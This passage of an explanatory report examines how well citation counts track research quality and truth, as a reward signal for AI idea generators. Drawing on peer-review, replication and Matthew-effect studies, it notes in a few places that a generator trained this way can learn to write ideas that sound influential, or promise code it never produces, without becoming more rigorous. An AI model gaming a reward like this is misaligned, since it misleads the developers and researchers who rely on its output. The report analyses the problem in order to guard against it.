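The two columns use different citation measures and different kinds of correlation, but the jump in Economics is too large for that to explain all of it. The main reason is that random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose that a paper's grade, as estimated from citations, is typically wrong by one star in either direction. If one paper deserves 3.2 stars and another 2.8, the estimates will put them in the right order only 61% of the time. If two departments with 50 papers each have true averages of 3.2 and 2.8, the typical error in each average is one star divided by the square root of 50, or 0.14, and the estimates will put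 the departments in the right order 98% of the time.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the papers share. If a department specialises in a method that researchers seldom cite, its average will be too low however many papers it submits. This may be why averaging helped so little in mathematics, or mathematics departments may differ less in quality.

A single highly cited paper can also distort a department's average. In *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis*, Pride and Knoth (2018) found a correlation of only 0.19 between biology departments' grades and their mean citations per paper. The correlation was this low because of one paper with 4,626 citations, nine times as many as everything else its department submitted. That department had the second-lowest grades among the 44 departments. Without the paper, the correlation was 0.78.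 Using the median instead of the mean gave 0.80 with the paper included.

Some of the highest correlations in this literature mostly reflect department size. Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 between the numbers of four-star and highly cited papers in mathematics departments, compared with 0.39 between their shares of each department's papers. A department with ten times as many papers will have more of both kinds, even if citations are unrelated to quality.

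An idea generator loses most of the benefit of averaging because each idea gets its own reward, and citations and expert grades agree least on single papers. Training on thousands of ideas does some averaging, which reduces random errors but not biases.

### Should citations replace the panels?

Checchi, Ciolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Have You Read This?*, put the cost of the 2014 REF, which used expert panels, at about £246 million, or £4,000 for each academic assessed. They regraded the submitted journal articles with a formula from Italy's national research assessment, where three of the five authors worked. In the 18 fields where the formula could grade at least three quarters of the submitted work, departments' average grades under the formula correlated at 0.81 with the panels' grades.

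Checchi and colleagues also calculated that universities would have received almost the same funding, with a correlation of 0.9997 between the actual and recalculated sums. The correlation is so high partly because large universities receive large sums under either method, and partly because they kept the panels' grades for the 35% of the assessment that did not concern publications. They present the exercise as a template for further work, not as policy advice. Pride and Knoth favour using citations to reduce the panels' workload, but they advise against relying on citations alone in fields where researchers cite little.

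HEFCE concluded that citations and similar indicators could not directly replace the panels. At least for physics, clinical medicine and public health, Traag and Waltman reject one common argument for this conclusion, that citations agree too little with the panels' judgements. But they don't recommend replacing the panels either, mainly because a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target (Goodhart's law).

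More fundamentally, citations measure only one part of quality. Of the REF's three criteria, they relate most directly to significance, and only for other researchers. Thelwall and Yang point out that a new treatment or an improvement in professional practice can be valuable without attracting citations. Citations may correlate with overall grades partly because papers that are strong in one respect tend to be strong in the others. If so, the correlation found in papers written by people need not hold for a generator's ideas. A researcher who produces influential work has usually also had to be careful, but a generator can learn to propose ideas that sound influential without becoming more rigorous.

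People who want citations to replace expert panels and people who object are mostly answering different questions. Citations can rank physics departments well and still be a poor way to choose between two physics ideas.

### How far experts agree with one another

Some of the mismatch between citations and expert grades arises because experts disagree with each other. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 11. The correlation between their yes-or-no decisions was about 0.33, although detailed scores would probably have shown somewhat more agreement.

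NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that many of the conflicting decisions involved borderline papers, and that the share of conflicts fell to 16% when the organisers discounted these. The two committees agreed much less on the best papers. One chose 29 for the conference's most prominent slots and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

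Disagreement of this kind limits how well any other measure can match the experts. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.4, even a perfect measure of what the reviewers have in common would have a correlation of only 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with one reviewer's scores, and 0.76 with the average of the two. If the REF's grades were about as reliable as that average, the correlation of 0.57 in Chemistry would be three quarters of the maximum possible. Nobody knows whether the grades are that reliable, because the REF has no published record of two panels independently grading the same papers.

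For Italy's national research assessments, the responsible agency graded a sample of journal articles with a bibliometric formula and also sent each one to two reviewers, as *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) describes. The agency concluded that the two methods agreed well enough to use both. *Do they agree?* (2015) disputes this, noting that it conflicts with most of the evidence from other countries. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) used the same data and found that the formula generally agreed with a reviewer about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other.

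That result is weaker evidence for citations than it seems, because two reviewers often agree poorly with each other. Adding reviewers to a panel can reduce this problem, but adding citing authors helps less because they do not judge independently.

### Can a citation-trained judge recognise well-reviewed papers?

Tong and colleagues tested more directly whether a judge trained on citations also learns something about quality. They gave it pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2026 and asked which would have more citations. They then checked whether it had picked the paper with the better review scores. The 30-billion-parameter judge did so in 88.5% of 611 pairs, compared with 76.8% for the same model before training. The 4-billion-parameter judge, which supplied the generator's reward, improved from 65.3% to 79.4%. As in their other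 tests, a pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper whichever came first.

But the pairs were easy. For each year, Tong and colleagues removed the half of the papers whose reviewers were least confident and the half whose reviewers disagreed most. Of the rest, they kept only the top and bottom tenth by average rating. If the two filters were independent, this left about one submission in twenty. They paired papers from the upper half of this group with papers from the lower half, and the typical gap in ratings was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

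The judge can tell papers that reviewers clearly liked from papers they clearly disliked, and training on citations made it better at this. The improvement is evidence that citations teach a model something about expert opinion, though some of it may only mean that the judge is less affected by the order of the papers. But the test leaves out the papers on which committees tend to split, which are the closest match to a batch of similar ideas from one generator.

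### Language models as an alternative

Developers could also have a general-purpose language model grade the quality of each idea instead of using citations. Thelwall and Yang report that in most fields ChatGPT's scores follow expert judgement more closely than long-term citation rates do, even though ChatGPT was given only titles and abstracts. These comparisons use the average REF grade of a paper's department as a stand-in for expert judgement of the paper, because the REF's individual grades no longer exist. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) calls the advantage over citations slight, and *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash performed about as well as citations. The models in these studies date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

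It is less clear what the scores measure. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, compared three models' scores with the internal reviews of 58 articles at a British university department. The scores correlated moderately with the reviewers' ratings, whether the models read the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models guess a paper's quality rather than evaluate it. The review *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) reports that agreement with peer reviewers is strong for some journals and conferences and almost absent for others. It also discusses a study suggesting that GPT-4's ratings mainly reflect how well an abstract communicates, not how rigorous the research is.

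Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, tested several kinds of model on articles from H1 Connect, a website where experts recommend papers. The models' output correlated positively but only moderately with citation indicators.

Citation counts and ChatGPT scores also have different weaknesses. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that, in several biomedical and technical fields, ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts written in more complex language, though these abstracts usually had slightly fewer citations. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a ChatGPT model gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they appeared to come from less prestigious institutions. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT's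 reports on retracted articles mentioned neither the retraction nor the problems behind it.

Citation data therefore don't train a reward model to score dense abstracts higher. It may do so anyway, because it starts as a general-purpose language model and may keep some of that model's preferences after training.

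## Whether true findings are cited more, and what happens after refutation

Even if citations agree with expert grades, they may not track truth, because reviewers can give top marks to a paper whose main claim later turns out to be wrong. The most direct test of a finding is replication, which means repeating the study with new data to see if the result holds. Since 2015, several large projects have repeated published experiments in batches, and other researchers have compared citations of the findings that held up with citations of those that did not.

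### Eighty papers and a gap of 153 citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used projects that had repeated experiments from leading psychology and economics journals and from the general science journals *Nature* and *Science*. They kept the 80 papers whose replication outcomes experts had also bet on in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. They counted a paper as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or less, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Forty of the 80 papers failed to replicate.

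| Journals | Papers | Failed to replicate | Later citations that acknowledge the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 41 | 25 | 12% (2016–2019) |
| Economics | 18 | 7 | 9% (2017–2019) |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 8 | 15% (2019) |

By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more Google Scholar citations than those that replicated, or almost 16 more per year. For comparison, recent papers in the three psychology journals received about 3 to 6 citations a year, and those in *Nature* and *Science* about 38 to 44. The estimated gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, but it did not differ significantly among the three journal groups.

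Some press accounts misreported this, including a Newswise press release that said the failed findings received "153 times more" citations. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out on his blog, Statmodeling, that the paper describes a difference of 153 citations, not a multiple.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated the citation gap with Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, and accounted for the different citation levels of the three projects. Controlling for the number of authors, the share of men among them and features of the experiment changed the estimate little. On a graded measure of replication success, a paper whose effect replicated at full size had 85 fewer citations than one whose effect vanished, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Papers that the traders had doubted also had more citations.

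The traders' success raises the question of why journals publish findings that experts doubt. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting. They have no direct evidence for this, because they could not see the papers that journals rejected, but an example shows how it could work. Suppose journals receive 400 papers, 100 for each combination of interesting or dull and solid or shaky, and reject only the 100 that are both dull and shaky. All 100 of the dull papers they publish are solid, but only 100 of the 200 interesting ones are, so the interesting published papers are less reliable on average.

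A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that surprising results are more likely to be flukes or errors and also attract more attention, which would explain the pattern without lenient reviewers. The cause matters for idea generators because Tong and colleagues trained their judge on arXiv preprints, many of which no journal had selected. A pattern caused by journals' choices should be weaker in their data, but one caused by surprise would remain.

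### What counts as a failed replication

The gap depends on sorting papers into two groups at p = 0.05. Carol Ting, whose criticism Gelman published, objects that one failed replication does not make the original finding a false positive, and asks whether the study would become replicable again if the next attempt succeeded. Some replications were also faulty. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several in the psychology project where the original authors found problems in the new data, but the public record still listed the replications as failures. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy concede that the projects usually repeated only one of a paper's several studies.

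The largest recent replication project, SCORE, shows how much the definition of replication matters. SCORE is a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern for 151 claims (55%), or 49% when each paper is counted once. The new samples were usually large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size, but the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

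Tyner and colleagues then applied thirteen definitions of success to these replications. Under the strictest, a paper passed if the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, and only 28.6% did. Under the most generous, a paper passed if the effect was significant when the original and new data were pooled. The 74.8% pass rate on that test is unsurprising, since the pooled data include the original positive result. The definitions applied to slightly different sets of papers, but a paper could clearly count as a success or a failure depending on the definition.

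Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result does not depend entirely on their cut-off, because it also held at a stricter threshold of 0.005. SCORE could provide a larger test, but the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that took part in the programme, lists nine SCORE papers, none devoted to citations. The Center's summary, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, reports that SCORE's measures of credibility are only weakly related to one another. If so, citations could hardly agree closely with all of them.

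### Studies that find no gap

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data and did not find the gap. Raff mainly objects that their Poisson model assumes the variance of the counts (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. In these data the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639, which is a standard deviation of about 710 citations.

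Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a standard correction for this problem, so the objection doesn't refute them. But with citation counts this spread out, 80 papers can settle little. The averages of two groups of 40 such papers will typically differ by about 160 citations by chance alone. One paper with 6,000 extra citations would raise its group's average by 150. Comparing papers within each project removes some of this variation, but a few heavily cited papers can still strongly influence the result.

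Raff found 139 papers in the shared data instead of 80 and could not work out which ones to drop, even with the original authors' help. Raff therefore used all of them and ran six regressions, which varied the statistical model and the citation database and sometimes added a set of medical replications. Papers that failed to replicate did not have significantly more citations in any of the six. Replication had no clear relationship with citations in Google Scholar, but papers that replicated had more citations in Semantic Scholar.

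Raff did not trust these results either, because they mixed fields with very different citation rates. The final model treated each field separately and followed citations year by year. It showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or the social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*.

Most other studies of psychology also find little or no relationship between citations and replicability. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that the citation gap is small and not significant when they use only the psychology project. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, combined 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded. They estimated that highly cited papers replicate slightly more often, but a Bayesian comparison, which weighs how well two hypotheses fit the data, favoured no relationship by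 13 to 1. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, likewise found that a paper's citations were unrelated to its replicability, although papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate.

Dougherty and Horne also looked for signs of reliability that don't require a replication. They used software to extract statistical results from articles, then calculated how strongly the data supported each of about 300,000 significant findings. The evidence was almost equally strong in papers with ten citations and papers with more than a thousand. This test is cruder than a replication because the software does not distinguish a paper's central result from a side check, but it covers far more papers.

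In psychology and economics, then, a citation count probably carries almost no information about whether a finding will replicate. The claim that failed findings attract more citations rests on one small set of papers and may not hold in a larger one. A reward model trained on citation counts from these fields would learn nothing useful about whether findings are true, but it would not necessarily learn to reward false ones.

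### Medicine and machine learning

Citations may be a better sign that a finding is true in fields where researchers have to use it. When Raff added the medical replications, the papers that replicated had more citations than those that failed. The same was true of a separate set of machine-learning papers that Raff had earlier tried to reproduce. Raff had often chosen these out of personal interest, so they are not a representative sample. A plausible reason for the difference between fields is that a machine-learning researcher who wants to build on a method has to get it working, and will drop it if it doesn't, while a psychologist can cite a finding as background even if nobody in the laboratory has tried to repeat it.

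In the machine-learning data, papers that released their code also had more citations. *Position* (2026) reports a larger version of this pattern at five leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2025, where papers with official public code had more than twice as many citations on average as those without. Open code may attract users, but groups that release it may also do better work or be better known. In either case, a reward model that takes abstracts as input could learn to predict more citations when an abstract promises code, and a generator can include that promise without producing any code.

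The most reassuring figures come from clinical medicine. Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, collected 89 studies of treatments, each with more than 2,000 citations. For 24 of them, they found later studies of the same question that were at least as large or had a stronger design. Twenty of the 24 replicated (83%), and the original effects were on average no larger than the later ones.

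An earlier analysis by John Ioannidis of highly cited clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 found a lower success rate. Later research had confirmed 44% of the studies, contradicted 16% and found smaller effects for another 16%, while 24% remained untested. Excluding the untested studies, the success rate was 58%. The two analyses used different criteria, which may explain part of the rise.

Neither figure shows that citations identify reliable work, because neither analysis compared highly cited studies with ordinary ones. Eighty of the 89 studies came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 81 were randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Their good record may reflect the quality of large trials, which would probably replicate well even if they were cited less. Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues checked whether the replicated and contradicted studies differed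 in citations per year, but only four studies were contradicted, which was too few to tell.

None of this evidence covers physics, the source of most of Tong and colleagues' training pairs. There is more reason to link citations with truth in computer science, the field on which Kale and colleagues trained their reward model, but the evidence comes only from Raff's one sample.

### Citations after a failed replication

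Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no sign that failed replications make citation counts a better guide to truth by leading researchers to stop citing the original papers. The citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and those that replicated stayed about the same after the replications came out. Only 12% of the later papers they read that cited failed findings acknowledged the failure, even though a remark that the evidence was mixed was enough to count.

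In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues studied citations to five psychology papers that researchers had especially good reason to change their minds about. Multi-laboratory replications, with samples 23 to 211 times as large as the originals, had found essentially no effect. The best known of the five is a 1998 paper by Roy Baumeister and colleagues on ego depletion, the idea that exercising self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The original study found a very large effect in 67 participants, but the replication, with 2,141 participants at 23 sites, found an effect close to zero.

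Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 citing articles and classified each citation as favourable, equivocal, unfavourable or impossible to classify. The 1998 paper received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the replication, and 199 in 2019. The share of favourable citations fell only from 79% to 77%. Unfavourable citations made up 7% in 2017, 2% in 2018 and 4% in 2019. Only about one in five citing articles mentioned the replication.

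The decline was larger for a 1988 paper on facial feedback, the idea that a person's facial expression affects how they feel. Its annual citations fell from 56 to 41 over the same period. The favourable share dropped from 88% to 78%, and the unfavourable share rose from zero to 7%. By 2019, 41% of articles citing it also cited the replication.

Researchers may have good reasons to keep citing a finding after a failed replication, such as a weaker procedure in the new study or support from other studies. Hardwicke and colleagues therefore checked whether authors gave such reasons. Of the 60 articles that cited the original favourably and also cited the replication, 31 defended the original, usually by pointing to differences in method, and 29 gave no counterargument. Many more articles cited the original without mentioning the replication.

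Larger samples suggest that citations decline modestly after a failed replication. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 psychology papers from 2008 that other laboratories had tried to replicate by 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by 5 to 9% compared with successful ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate. Their model estimated an average of 20.8 citations a year after the failure, 14% below the 24.1 expected without it, and the gap grew with time.

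These results are compatible. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 100 failed papers to have a good chance of detecting a drop like theirs, and von Hippel may have had too few, since his 98 papers included successes as well as failures. But Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated or that nobody had tested. Psychologists were losing confidence in small experiments throughout these years, so papers of this kind might have lost citations even without a failed replication.

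Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, used a comparison group to study 204 economics papers with published replications, 111 of which refuted the original. For each paper, they looked for others from the same year and field whose citations had developed in the same way until the replication came out. For a paper with 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years, one with 2, 6 and 7 was a better match than one with 1, 4 and 10, although all three have 15 in total. Any later difference between the matched papers could then reasonably be an effect of the replication. Coupé and Reed found no evidence that the refuted papers lost citations.

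Wallrich and Röseler (2026), in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, are running a similar comparison with a database of over 1,000 replications from many fields, and the team presented preliminary results in May 2026. The same researchers lead FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, which builds tools that show people replications as they search and write, including a browser extension and a plug-in for the reference manager Zotero. If many researchers adopt such tools, future citation counts may reflect failed replications better than the counts in today's training sets, which come from authors who mostly worked without them.

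### Retracted and contradicted papers

Retraction has a much stronger effect. A journal retracts a paper by formally withdrawing it, usually because of misconduct or a serious error. Coupé and Reed cite two studies that matched retracted biomedical papers with similar ones and found that annual citations were 65% and 69% lower after retraction. Other papers on related subjects also lost 5 to 10% of their annual citations, and earlier papers by the same researchers lost 6.9%, except where the researchers had reported the error themselves.

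Even so, Coupé and Reed list nine studies, including Schneider and colleagues (2020) and Hsiao and Schneider (2021), as evidence that researchers keep citing retracted and discredited work, sometimes favourably. They also mention a ranking of the most cited retracted papers, several of which were cited more after retraction than before.

Medical claims that are contradicted by better evidence but not retracted can also keep their supporters. Hardwicke and colleagues describe work by Tatsioni and colleagues (2007), who found that some observational studies continued to receive favourable citations after randomised trials had strongly contradicted their claims. Observational studies record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment, so a pill can appear beneficial because the people who take it have healthier habits.

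### How little a refutation changes the reward

The table shows how the citation total of a hypothetical paper, which would otherwise earn 20 citations a year for ten years, changes if it fails to replicate or is retracted after year five. It uses Clark and colleagues' 14% for a failed replication and the lower of the two retraction figures.

| After year five | Total citations | Citations per year | Kale and colleagues' class |
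|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 20 | High |
| Failed replication | 186 | 18.6 | High |
| Retraction | 135 | 13.5 | Medium |

In Kale and colleagues' system, the failed replication doesn't change the label and the retraction lowers it by one class. Tong and colleagues' filter gives a similar result. It would discard a pair with 200 and 186 citations because the gap is too small, so the judge would not be trained on it to prefer the first paper, which was the sound one. It would keep a pair with 200 and 135 citations, with the sound paper as the winner.

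Even the retraction row overstates how often citation data contain a correction. Journals rarely retract papers, and most findings never face a replication that could refute them. Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues found no suitable replication for 65 of their 89 clinical studies, though each had more than 2,000 citations. Replications also take time. The psychology papers that von Hippel followed appeared in 2008, and their replications in 2015. Many papers in the generators' training data are less than seven years old, so if some of their findings are false, few citing authors can have known it.

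Citations that criticize a paper also raise its count. Suppose 50 of a paper's 60 citations warn readers about its error, while another paper has 40 citations, all from researchers who built on it. The gap of 20 is a third of the higher count, so the pair passes Tong and colleagues' filter, and the judge is rewarded for choosing the flawed paper. The 50 warnings also count as successes in Li and Jacobson's predictor and Kale and colleagues' classes.

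Such papers seem unusual, though, because authors seldom criticise what they cite. Even for prominent findings that had failed to replicate, usually only 2 to 12% of citations were critical. Most citations of a refuted paper come from authors who accept its claim or mention it without taking a position.

### Sorting citations into supporting and disputing

Classifying citations and removing the critical ones from the count, or subtracting them, would improve the signal only slightly. If a refuted paper has 100 citations and 12 of them acknowledge the failure, removing those 12 leaves 88, and subtracting them as well leaves 76. On the logarithmic scale that Li and Jacobson use, going from 100 to 76 lowers the score from 4.6 to 4.3, about the same as the difference between 20 citations and 15.

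Critical citations are also hard to detect accurately because they are rare. Suppose a program classifies both critical and non-critical citations with 95% accuracy, and 30 out of 1,000 are critical. It will catch about 28 of the 30, but it will also wrongly flag about 49 of the other 970, so nearly two thirds of its flags will be mistakes. If 120 of the 1,000 are critical, as in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample of refuted papers, the share of mistaken flags drops to 28%. The program would therefore work best on papers already known to be doubtful, where developers need it least.

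Even 95% would be hard to reach. In Hardwicke and colleagues' study, one researcher classified each citation, a second checked it, and they changed 5% of the classifications after discussion. The checker could see the first researcher's answer, so two people working separately would probably have disagreed more often. Studies also define negative citations differently. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy would count a citation that mentioned mixed evidence as negative, while Hardwicke and colleagues might call it equivocal. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI might soon take over this sorting. Language models can now read far more citing articles than any team of researchers, but they would still need an agreed definition.

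A perfect classifier would not solve the main problem, because it could only show whether authors wrote in support of a claim when they cited it. After the ego-depletion replication, 77% of citations to the 1998 paper were still favourable, so a reward based on supporting citations alone would score the paper almost as highly as before.

Developers could instead reward ideas directly for reliability. Some signs of it seem to be visible before anyone runs a replication, since traders in the prediction markets anticipated many of the failures. One such sign is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect if it exists, which was higher in the papers that replicated. But SCORE, the largest recent source of replication results, covers 164 papers, far too few to replace hundreds of thousands of citation comparisons.

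A generated idea also has no result to replicate, and a well-designed study can be worth running even if its hypothesis turns out to be false. A reward model could check whether the proposed study would be able to show that the hypothesis is false, for example by having enough participants to detect a small effect, but training the model on citation counts does little to encourage this check.

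## The Matthew effect: papers cited because they are already cited

A paper that already has many citations is easier to find and looks safer to cite, so it tends to attract more. The sociologist Robert Merton described the wider pattern in 1968, arguing that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more.

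Merton saw two ways status helps a scientist. Colleagues may think better of a paper because of who wrote it. Status also brings money, equipment and talented students, which can make later papers better. Citations mislead about quality in the first case, but not necessarily in the second. In either case, a generator trained on citations can learn to imitate the style of a famous laboratory's work without having its equipment.

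### Price's model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed the same pattern in the citations between papers and called it cumulative advantage, as the review *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) recounts. His 1976 model made the idea precise:

chance of getting the next citation = (*k* + *a*) ÷ (the sum of *k* + *a* over all papers)

Here *k* is the number of citations a paper has now, and *a* is its starting attractiveness, which gives uncited papers a chance of being cited. If *a* is 1, a paper with nine citations is ten times as likely to get the next one as an uncited paper. If *a* is 10, it is only 1.9 times as likely.

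Two equally good papers, A and B, start with no citations and *a* = 1. Each is equally likely to get the first citation. If A gets it, A's weight is 2 and B's is 1, so A has a two-thirds chance of getting the second. After two citations, the possible splits are 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2, each with probability one third. The splits remain equally likely at every later stage, so after 60 citations, all 61 splits from 60–0 to 0–60 have the same probability. In the long run, A's share of the citations is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This also holds for two papers in a field of thousands, if we count only the citations to those two.

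Tong and colleagues' filter, which requires a gap of at least 8 citations and 30% of the higher count, would discard only the 11 most even of the 61 splits. The other 50, or 82%, would go into the training set with one paper labelled as better. If each of the 60 citations were an independent coin toss, only about 16% of pairs would pass. The filter removes most of the luck when citing authors choose independently, but much less when they follow one another.

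The result depends heavily on *a*:

| Starting attractiveness (*a*) | Leader's average share of the pair's citations in the long run | Pairs of equally good papers that differ by at least 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 82% |
| 3 | 66% | 68% |
| 10 | 59% | 43% |
| 100 | 53% | 1% |

We cannot tell from citation counts alone which row is closest to the truth, because differences in merit can produce the same counts as feedback. Suppose citations do not influence one another, but papers differ in merit. In some pairs A deserves 90% of the citations, in others 50% or 10%, and every split is equally common. Averaged over all pairs, the chance of any sequence of citations is exactly the same as in Price's model with *a* = 1.

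Feedback among papers that start out equal probably can't explain all of the inequality in citations. For papers of the same age, Price's model gives the most-cited tenth about a third of all citations if *a* is 1, and about a sixth if *a* is 10. Bornmann and Leydesdorff found that the top tenth of articles from 2010 received almost half of the citations. Either papers differ from the start, in field, merit or visibility, or *a* is below 1, which would make the feedback stronger than in the table's first row.

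### Prizes

To separate status from merit, researchers need something that changes a paper's status but not the paper. Merton pointed to people who narrowly miss an honor. The French Academy has only 40 members, so whoever would have taken a 41st chair may be just as able as a member but lacks the title.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied this effect among scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American position. They used only papers that the scientists had written beforehand, because the appointment could not have improved those. They matched each one with a very similar paper by a scientist who had come close to being appointed. The two papers had nearly identical citation histories up to the appointment, so a later gap would be due to the appointed scientist's new status.

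The winners' papers gained citations, but the effect was small and short-lived. It looked much larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled only for the quality of the scientists and not of each paper, so studies with cruder controls may have attributed citations to fame that were due to the quality of the papers.

Azoulay told MIT News that the effect of status was much larger when there was more reason to doubt the quality of the science or the scientist. Papers gained more if they were in new areas, combined several fields or appeared in less prominent journals, where the gain was nearly twice as great, according to The Scientist. Scientists who were less established before the appointment also gained more.

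The study probably understates the Matthew effect as a whole. The runners-up were prominent too, so they were much closer in status to the winners than an unknown is to a star. The design also deliberately leaves out the benefits of money and students. Still, the study is good evidence against the idea that an author's fame is the main reason established papers keep collecting citations.

A journal's standing may also affect how often its papers are cited. *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) cites a study in which papers from a journal that has since closed had 20% fewer citations than comparable papers in active journals. It also cites studies from neuroscience, political science, astronomy and physics in which women received fewer citations than men for similar work.

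### The top of the list

Some papers get extra attention just because of their place in a list. Every weekday, arXiv publishes a list of new papers. Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list later received about twice as many citations as those further down.

Part of the reason is that authors compete for the top of the list, which follows the order of submission after a daily deadline. Many authors submit just after the deadline. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) examined 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 and treated those submitted in the first ten minutes as self-promoted. These had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted more than half an hour after the deadline, so authors seem to know which of their papers will be well cited.

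On quiet days, though, a paper could reach first place without its author trying. Haque and Ginsparg separated these papers from the rest:

| arXiv section | Extra citations for all papers in first place | Extra citations for those there by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% |

The figures compare median citations with those of papers lower on the list, and they are rough because only 147 astrophysics papers reached first place by accident. Still, the papers were at the top for a single day, while the citations accumulated over more than three years. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produced a few early citations, which then attracted others. *Last but not Least* (2010) reports that papers near the end of the list also gain readers and citations. Many people read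 the announcements in reverse order.

A weekly email from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, provides a cleaner test. It announces about 20 new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until 2015, the order depended on when staff finished their checks, which authors could not predict. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the first paper received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The citation estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. Lower positions affected views and downloads but made no clear difference to citations. The NBER has since randomised the order.

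An advantage of this size would change few of Tong and colleagues' labels. If two equally good papers would each have had 100 citations and one gained 27%, the gap would be 21% of the higher count, and the filter would discard the pair. A gain of 44%, the astrophysics figure, would be just enough for the pair to pass. Such luck therefore matters most when it adds to other advantages or when later citations amplify it.

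Extra attention does not always lead to citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a trial that made randomly chosen articles in eleven journals free to read. These articles had more downloads but were no more likely to have been cited a year later. Haque and Ginsparg also describe evidence that attention can lead to citations. Research covered by a newspaper normally gained citations, but research it covered during a strike that stopped its distribution did not.

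### Seeing the citation count

None of these studies tests whether the count itself influences researchers. In their survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of respondents how often others had cited a paper and how it ranked in its field, then asked them to rate its quality on a 100-point scale. The other 85% rated papers without this information.

Seeing the count lowered the average rating by about 3 points for papers in the less-cited half of their field and made almost no difference for the more-cited half. Respondents rated the more-cited half 4.7 points higher without the count and 7.1 points higher with it. This increase in the gap was borderline significant for overall quality and clearer for novelty and generalisability. Ratings of validity (whether the work is sound) fell by only about 2 points, which could be chance. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that researchers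 feel surer of their own judgement of validity.

Three points is small, since individual ratings typically vary by about 17. But the respondents had already cited these papers, and many probably knew roughly how famous they were. Teplitskiy and colleagues expect a larger effect on people seeing a paper for the first time. If so, search engines that display citation counts could be lowering readers' opinion of most papers, since only the top tenth benefited in one version of the analysis.

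The survey also found that researchers tend to discover highly cited papers earlier in a project, more often through colleagues or talks, and to know their contents better. A paper found early has more chance to change the project than one found during the final draft. Citations to famous papers may therefore reflect more influence partly because researchers find those papers earlier, and not only because the papers are more useful. The survey's data are correlational, so they can't separate these explanations.

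### AI readers follow the crowd too

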